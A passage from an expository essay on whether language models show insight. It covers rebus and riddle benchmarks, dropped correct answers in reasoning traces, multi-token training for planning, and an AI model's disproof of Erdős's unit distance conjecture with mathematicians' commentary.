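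Models also described the literal content of the photographs in 22.8% of their wrong answers, compared with 8.9% for people. This would fit with a photograph of a tool making it harder to think of a screwdriver as a drink, but processing three images might also just interfere with the model's reasoning. The word versions may also be unusually easy for language models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed the words. The study didn't test people on them.

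The model's own text can have a similar effect. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AhaPro* with rebus puzzles, which encode a phrase in pictures or the arrangement of words, such as "stand" written above "I" for "I understand". Their benchmark has 300 Chinese and 100 English puzzles. They selected traces in which a model had a wrong answer and noticed that it conflicted with a clue. The model then continued with either all its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a short statement of the evidence and the conflict.

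| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Found the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

The earlier text made the models more likely to keep their first answer, much as abandoned branches lowered accuracy in Feng and colleagues' experiment. But when a model dropped a wrong answer after the text was removed, it seldom found the right one. Without the text, Qwen 3.7 Plus solved five more puzzles and Qwen 3.8 Max solved two more. Removing the text also caused more errors in traces where the model had been right.

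In another experiment, the researchers gave three models extra information about 100 picture puzzles. Describing each picture's contents raised accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points. Adding a hint about how the puzzle worked then changed accuracy by 5, 1 and −2 points. If the models had mainly lacked the right way of reading the puzzle, the hint should have helped more. The hint may have been too general, or the models may have already considered that kind of reading but failed to apply it.

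### Right answers found and dropped

Models sometimes write the right answer in a trace and then give a different one. Mizumoto and colleagues call this verification failure and regard it as a failure of self-evaluation. They found it in 39% of Grok 4's wrong answers, 31% of DeepSeek-R1's, 25% of Claude Opus 4's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. By this count, Grok 4's score would have risen from 37% to 62% if it had given the right answer whenever that answer appeared in its trace.

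These figures probably overstate the failures of judgment. The researchers counted every wrong response in which the correct answer appeared anywhere before the final line, but a model that lists dozens of words will sometimes include the right one without treating it as a serious candidate. Such a case would be evidence of broad guessing rather than of an insight that the model discarded.

Ismayilzada and colleagues describe similar cases as overthinking, but one of their examples has another explanation. The question asks for a property of cinema that also describes Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union. The model identified "close-up" and then answered "plan". The pun works in Russian, where the phrase for "close-up" contains the word for "plan", but not in English. The model's answer was marked wrong, although it fits Operation Barbarossa better than the official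 answer does.

Guo and colleagues used a more detailed measure. After each step of a trace, they scored the model's position as

Q = (q_A + q_E + q_V) / 3

where q_A is 1 if the preferred answer is correct and 0 if not, q_E measures how much of the necessary evidence the model has used, and q_V measures how well the evidence fits its current answer. This can detect progress before the model reaches the right answer. The eleven models often reached a better position during a substantial revision and then failed to adopt it. GPT-5.5 did this in 7.7% of such cases and Doubao 2.1 Pro, a ByteDance model, in 60.2%.

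Still, changing the answer helped on balance. In traces with identifiable first and last answers, the last was right more often for every model, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Both answers come from the same trace, so puzzle difficulty can't explain this difference, though it could partly explain the result in *The Illusion of Insight*. The type of problem also matters. Guo and colleagues found 0.53 "aha moments" per rebus puzzle but only 0.03 per problem on MATH-500, one of the main sets in the earlier study.

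These counts are approximate because language models helped label the traces and the amount of visible text varied widely. GPT-5.5's traces averaged 154 characters and Kimi K3's averaged 19,205, so GPT-5.5's are almost certainly summaries.

### Planning before the first token

Writing a riddle can require more planning than solving one. In the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers," the writer needs to have the answer in mind before choosing "shoes" and "spies", even though it comes last. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that ordinary next-token training is poorly suited to such tasks.

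They tested this with artificial tasks. In the simplest, each of several parents has many children, and the model has to produce two children followed by the parent they share. The model is given only examples of such triplets, not the whole family graph, and must produce new valid ones. The easiest method is to choose the parent first and then any two of its children. But the parent has to come last in the output, so to use this method the model must choose the parent before writing anything.

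Next-token training does little to teach the model this method. When the model learns to predict the parent, both children are already in its input, so it can look up their shared parent. It therefore gets no practice in choosing a parent beforehand. To predict the second child, it has to learn which children go with the first, pair by pair. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The argument is that next-token training needs far more data, not that it makes the task impossible.

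Reversing the order would solve the problem here, since a model that writes the parent first needs no hidden plan. For three other tasks, no order is easy. In one, the model has to name three points that are all linked to one another, so each choice constrains the other two. The researchers scored the models by

(number of different outputs that are valid and new) / (number of outputs sampled)

so a model gets no credit for copying a training example or repeating itself.

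They then trained a multi-token version of the model, which was also trained to predict the whole output at once, with meaningless placeholders in place of the earlier tokens. Without the children as input when predicting the parent, the model could not use the shortcut. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, this raised the score nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involve finding connections in a stored graph. Small diffusion models also outscored next-token models of similar size, by up to five times. Next-token models failed mainly by reproducing training examples.

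The retrained Gemma model improved through training but still wrote its answers one token at a time, so stepwise output did not itself prevent it from planning ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes before starting a line, which also shows that an ordinary language model can learn some planning of this kind.

For the other change, Nagarajan and colleagues used random strings of characters, called seeds, to vary the output instead of relying on drawing each token at random. They put a seed before every training example and new seeds before the test outputs. The model then produced varied and original outputs even when the software always chose the most probable token. In several settings, this worked better than drawing tokens at random.

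A seed may help because it lets the model settle on one plan at the start instead of weighing many at every token. The researchers present this as speculation and say they don't understand why arbitrary seeds work. The method also requires special training, and they don't know whether it would help on realistic tasks.

The researchers didn't test written reasoning in their experiments. They doubt it is an efficient way to look for original ideas, because a model might have to write out and reject an enormous number of candidates. That may be true of the task with three linked points. But a model asked for a joke about spies could write the punchline, "sneakers", in its chain of thought before composing the question, so the plan would be written down instead of hidden.

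The paper's "leap of thought" means making several coordinated choices before writing anything, while the output's required structure stays fixed. This also differs from insight. The researchers leave out what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformative creativity, which is closer to finding a new representation.

### What a correct answer leaves open

A model may have seen the answer before. Ismayilzada and colleagues checked for this with 580 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly in Russian but not in English. They showed the model each original question among slightly altered versions, placing the original in positions the model otherwise tended to avoid. It picked the original about 73% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The model may sometimes have picked the original because the wording was more natural, but the researchers reasonably conclude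 that it had probably seen these questions in training. Mizumoto and colleagues recommend using new riddles and keeping them private until testing is over.

Private riddles would rule out memorized answers, but a model could still solve them by trying many candidates one after another. One-word answers make this hard to detect. With "cheese", the model would find the new reading and the answer at the same time, so its chance of success would jump suddenly whether it had reinterpreted the words or reached the right candidate on a list. A better test would use problems that the model solves only some of the time and that still require some work after the new idea.

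Researchers could then measure the chance of success after every sentence, as Bachmann and colleagues did, and also test whether the new idea transfers. The likely results would be:

| How the model solves the problem | Chance of success during the trace | Effect of giving the key sentence to a model stuck on a related problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the answer | high from the start, or once the answer comes up | little help, because the answer is different |
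| Tries candidates in sequence | low until it writes the right candidate | little help, because it still has to find another candidate |
| Changes its representation | rises when it describes the problem in a new way, before it has an answer | more likely to succeed |

In the tree problem, the key sentence might say that the ground need not be level. If that sentence changes how the model represents the problem, the model's chance of solving it should rise before the model mentions a hill. The same sentence should also help with another puzzle that seems impossible on a flat surface, such as making four equal triangles from six matches, which can be solved by building a pyramid. A sentence that only proposes another arrangement of the trees on level ground should not help with either problem.

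The model might still have remembered the general trick of adding a dimension, so the problems would need to depend on ideas that are rare or absent in its training text. Researchers would also have to check the hidden states of the preceding tokens, in case the new representation formed before the model wrote it down.

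## The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

A model can't have memorized the answer to an unsolved problem, so open research problems avoid the main weakness of riddles and quiz questions. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its reasoning models had settled a geometry question open since 1946. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a new general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics, and no outside program searched through proof strategies for it. The company had been testing it on a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

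*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, checked by the nine mathematicians, followed by comments from each of them. The comments are valuable because one of the nine had considered the decisive idea before but did not pursue it.

### Erdős's grid

If you mark n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

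Erdős did better by choosing a different distance in the grid and then rescaling. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². The numbers in each sum can be coordinate differences in either order and with any signs, so a point deep inside a grid with whole-number coordinates has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 turns that distance into 1, so a large grid has about 8n pairs.

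The trick works because 65 = 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by the next such prime, 17, gives 1,105 and 32 partners per point. Multiplying by 29 gives 32,045 and 64 partners. Each new prime doubles the number of partners, but the primes get larger and the grid has to be wider than the chosen distance, so each doubling costs more than the last. The total number of pairs is about

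n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero, though very slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better: for any fixed δ > 0, n^(1+δ) pairs are impossible once n is large enough. In 1995 he published an offer of $500 for a proof or disproof. The best known upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n and some fixed δ > 0. The proof doesn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton and one of the nine, showed that it can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is about 1.2, so the gain is small except for very large sets.

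### A fixed scale and a growing degree

Erdős's grid is easier to generalize if we treat each point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call a + bi a Gaussian integer when a and b are whole numbers.

Larger number systems include more roots. Adding √5, for example, gives numbers of the form a + bi + c√5 + di√5, which have four coefficients instead of two. The number of coefficients is the degree of the system. Each of these numbers is still a point in the plane, but those with whole coefficients lie arbitrarily close together, so there are infinitely many of them within any radius.

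Each number also has other positions, and the construction uses them to get a finite set. For example, replacing √5 with −√5 moves 2 − √5 (about −0.24) to 2 + √5 (about 4.24). In a suitable system of degree 2f, every number has f positions. The construction keeps only the numbers whose positions all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen center, then plots one position of each. It also allows fractions with a fixed denominator.

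Erdős let the scale grow within one number system, whereas the model fixed the scale and let the degree of the number system grow. In the model's construction, the points stay within the same disk and become denser as their number grows exponentially with f.

Pairs at distance 1 come from adding a number with absolute value 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5, to a point. The prime 5 gives this number because it splits into the factors 2 + i and 2 − i in the Gaussian integers, and dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. In the systems that the proof uses, a number with absolute value 1 in one position has absolute value 1 in every position. Adding it therefore moves a point by exactly 1 in every position, so a point well inside the limit stays inside.

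In a system of degree 2f, a suitable prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair. In each pair, either factor can be divided by the other, so a single prime gives 2^f combinations. Some combinations don't correspond to an actual number in the system, and this loss can also grow exponentially. The proof therefore needs systems of ever higher degree in which the loss grows slowly enough and the same primes keep splitting. Number theorists already knew how to build such systems using infinite class field towers.

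Suppose a set of n points has at least B^f pairs, where n is at most A^f and B is larger than A. Then it has at least n^(log B / log A) pairs. With the invented values A = 100 and B = 110, the exponent is about 1.02 for every f, which would be enough to refute the conjecture. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That proof uses only one prime, an improvement Sawin found after reading the model's proof, which used several.

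### No early sign of success

Sawin explains in the companion paper that the obvious way to generalize the grid, repeating Erdős's construction in a larger number system and letting the scale grow, only gives Erdős's bound again. The number of partners per point depends on how many small primes split in the system, and the number of points depends on how large those primes are. For large scales, the prime number theorem gives the same main terms in every system, whether its degree is 4 or 40. The smaller terms help at some scales and hurt at others, so no system looks better than another.

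A mathematician who tried systems of higher and higher degree in this way would see no improvement and have no reason to continue. The bound improves only if one raises the degree and also stops raising the scale, so a search that kept only changes that improved the bound would fail. The problem is therefore a good test of whether a model can do more than refine what it already has, although a model could still solve it in small steps if it judged them by something other than the bound.

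Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number systems whose degree stayed bounded. He writes that he thought of letting the degree grow but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Trying it takes a lot of time, and intuition is little help. One has to decide how big the primes and the region should be, whether to take large products, and how much splitting to require, given that more splitting makes the systems harder to find.

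So at least one expert had thought of raising the degree, but the model found a combination of choices that made the idea work and proved that it did.

### Patience, breadth or ingenuity

Thomas Bloom, who had put the problem on a list of ten favorite Erdős problems a month earlier, explains in the companion paper how people could have missed the construction. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős consistently believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough class field theory to recognize that suitable ones exist. Bloom attributes the model's success to its patience with approaches that people might dismiss and its knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

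The history of the techniques supports his point about breadth. Researchers had already used class field towers to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument much like the model's to find a single number with a bounded denominator, whereas the model needed many. Arul Shankar adds that in some areas of number theory, people routinely fix a prime and vary the number system. The model connected things that rarely occur together, as in Prystawski and colleagues' experiment with artificial worlds, but it also had to find out which ones to connect.

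Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, suggests that mathematicians may have been anchored to the belief that the conjecture was true, or unfamiliar with the area of mathematics required for the solution. In his view, well-known problems with fairly short, clever solutions have been rare, though he suspects many more will now turn up. He adds that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while AI systems go through whole lists of problems and solve some of them.

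Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' combined expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent on the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to form such a group. No one can test that claim now that the answer is known, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Shankar calls the proof extremely ingenious and concludes that current models can have original ideas and carry them out.

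Sawin's argument counts against explaining the proof by patience alone, because persisting with the obvious path would have produced nothing. But a patient model might also have tried many less obvious paths, and a person who had the same idea suddenly could have written the same proof.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

When W. T. Gowers, a Fields medalist, first heard the news, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim that this happened.

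To make the comparison more precise, Gowers uses a measure of difficulty that he has discussed with colleagues. It is roughly

2^k + t

where k is the length in bits of the hints that an expert would need, and t is the time the expert would then take to reconstruct the proof. There are 2^k possible hints of k bits, so an expert without the hint could in principle try them all. These invented figures, with t in hours, show the trade-off:

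| Hint given to the expert | k | 2^k | t | 2^k + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| A general direction | 5 | 32 | 40 | 72 |
| A detailed outline | 10 | 1,024 | 5 | 1,029 |

The general direction gives the lowest total, so the proof's difficulty would be 72. The longer hint saves another 35 hours, but there are so many possible hints of that length that finding it would be harder. Gowers acknowledges that the formula ignores the time needed to explore the hints. In this example, an expert who couldn't quickly recognize the bad directions might spend 40 hours on each of the 32, or 1,280 hours in total, which is longer than working without a hint.

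For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. The hint chooses between two options, so it takes one bit to state, but it conveys more information because it is so surprising. An expert who gave a counterexample a 1 in 16 chance would gain four bits from it. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. His next hint is to look at Erdős's construction, which would lead naturally to other number systems. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded in size.

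Gowers has the impression that the full sequence of hints would be fairly short, even allowing for surprise, because so many of the ideas were already in the literature. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances would have needed a much longer sequence. He calls this wild speculation and says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to make a detailed assessment.

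His estimate depends heavily on the third hint. Gowers thinks it would be short in context, since part of it could be a generic suggestion to vary something that had been fixed. But Sawin doubted the hint would reduce the rest to an exercise, and Tsimerman's list of undecided choices suggests that an expert would need several more bits. Even so, 12 bits would leave only 4,096 possibilities. A model could work through many of them one at a time if it could recognize the right one without fully developing each. A short sequence therefore makes it more plausible that small steps were enough.

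### What the chain of thought leaves out

Shankar reports that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to construct a counterexample, not prove the conjecture. It went quickly through a great many ideas from different areas of mathematics. When it reached the crucial one, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", it worked toward the proof quite methodically.

Alon and colleagues quote another passage, in which the model writes that the best arrangements might need numbers of enormous degree. It adds that this could be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance, then writes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Turning a complication into something to exploit looks like the change of representation that psychologists associate with insight.

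But OpenAI published only an abridged version of the chain, which may leave out earlier forms of the idea and so make a gradual development look sudden. Readers also can't tell how many approaches the model rejected before this one, or how often it came back to number fields. Shankar doesn't say which version of the chain he read. The published proof isn't a record of the process either, because people used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to improve the presentation after the model had produced the mathematics.

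OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing, but success rates for whole attempts don't show where the model overcame the difficulty. To find out, researchers would have to continue the original trace many times from just before and just after the crucial paragraph. Outsiders can't do this because they have only an abridged version, and even the complete trace might not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

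Gowers sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores possible hints much less efficiently than people do, but he raises a similar possibility, that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each written step. The experiments with rhymes and two-hop questions make this somewhat plausible, so the model may have considered and dropped some ideas without writing them down. The model is much less likely to have worked out the whole construction that way, given how quickly unwritten chains of inference break down in other models.

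### The same design after 15 rounds

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that makes its exploration explicit. An outside program has a language model propose many strategies in parallel and then look for flaws in each. In further calls, the model merges random groups of proposals, keeping the objections attached. A shared directory stores useful lemmas, failed approaches and exactly where they failed, so later rounds can build on them. The system divides a strategy into sections of a proof only once the strategy is specific enough.

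After OpenAI's announcement, Lin and colleagues ran the system on the unit distance problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft that they say independently reached the central architecture of OpenAI's solution. The draft aims for a bound of the same form, with an explicit value for the extra exponent, but they do not present it as a verified proof.

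The run supports Bloom and Gowers, because it suggests that many explicit attempts, with a record of what failed, can lead to the same idea. The program probably contributed a lot, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% on its own and 54.0% within the system on 300 theorem-proving tasks from research papers. However, exploring in this way can lose a rare but promising strategy when the system merges many versions of a more common one.

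The model had no internet access, so it could not look up the published proof, but the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false. If they asked for a counterexample in their prompt, they gave the model Gowers's first hint. They also selected this single run as a case study, and it can't show whether OpenAI's model found the idea in a similar way.

### Results from 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from a newer model, which began training on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

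OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers this claim unverified until others can replicate the results with the model.

The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families correspond to roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families, which would be about 6% of all the problems. These aren't exact success rates, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Wood objected in May that a single success doesn't show how often AI systems claim a proof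 and are wrong. The new figures only partly answer this objection, because they don't separate problems the model gave up on from those where it produced a false proof.

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Of the results, 42% have complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More corrections are likely among the results without complete Lean proofs.

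If most of the results hold up, they weaken the idea that AI systems have an advantage mainly in finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 (21%). In May, Gowers himself had bet that AI systems would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

One of the new proofs, 199 pages long, concerns the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly the primes are spaced. It shows that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing part of that region. The proof has a Lean version, but it didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure and may have needed far more computing than the average result. According to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods compatible, so this result too may owe more to combining known techniques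 than to inventing new ones.

The release contains little information about how the model found its proofs. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, and Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces" because they are so compressed. For the other 362 families, readers have only the finished proofs. Like the coloring argument for the chessboard, these proofs could have come from a sudden idea or a long series of attempts.
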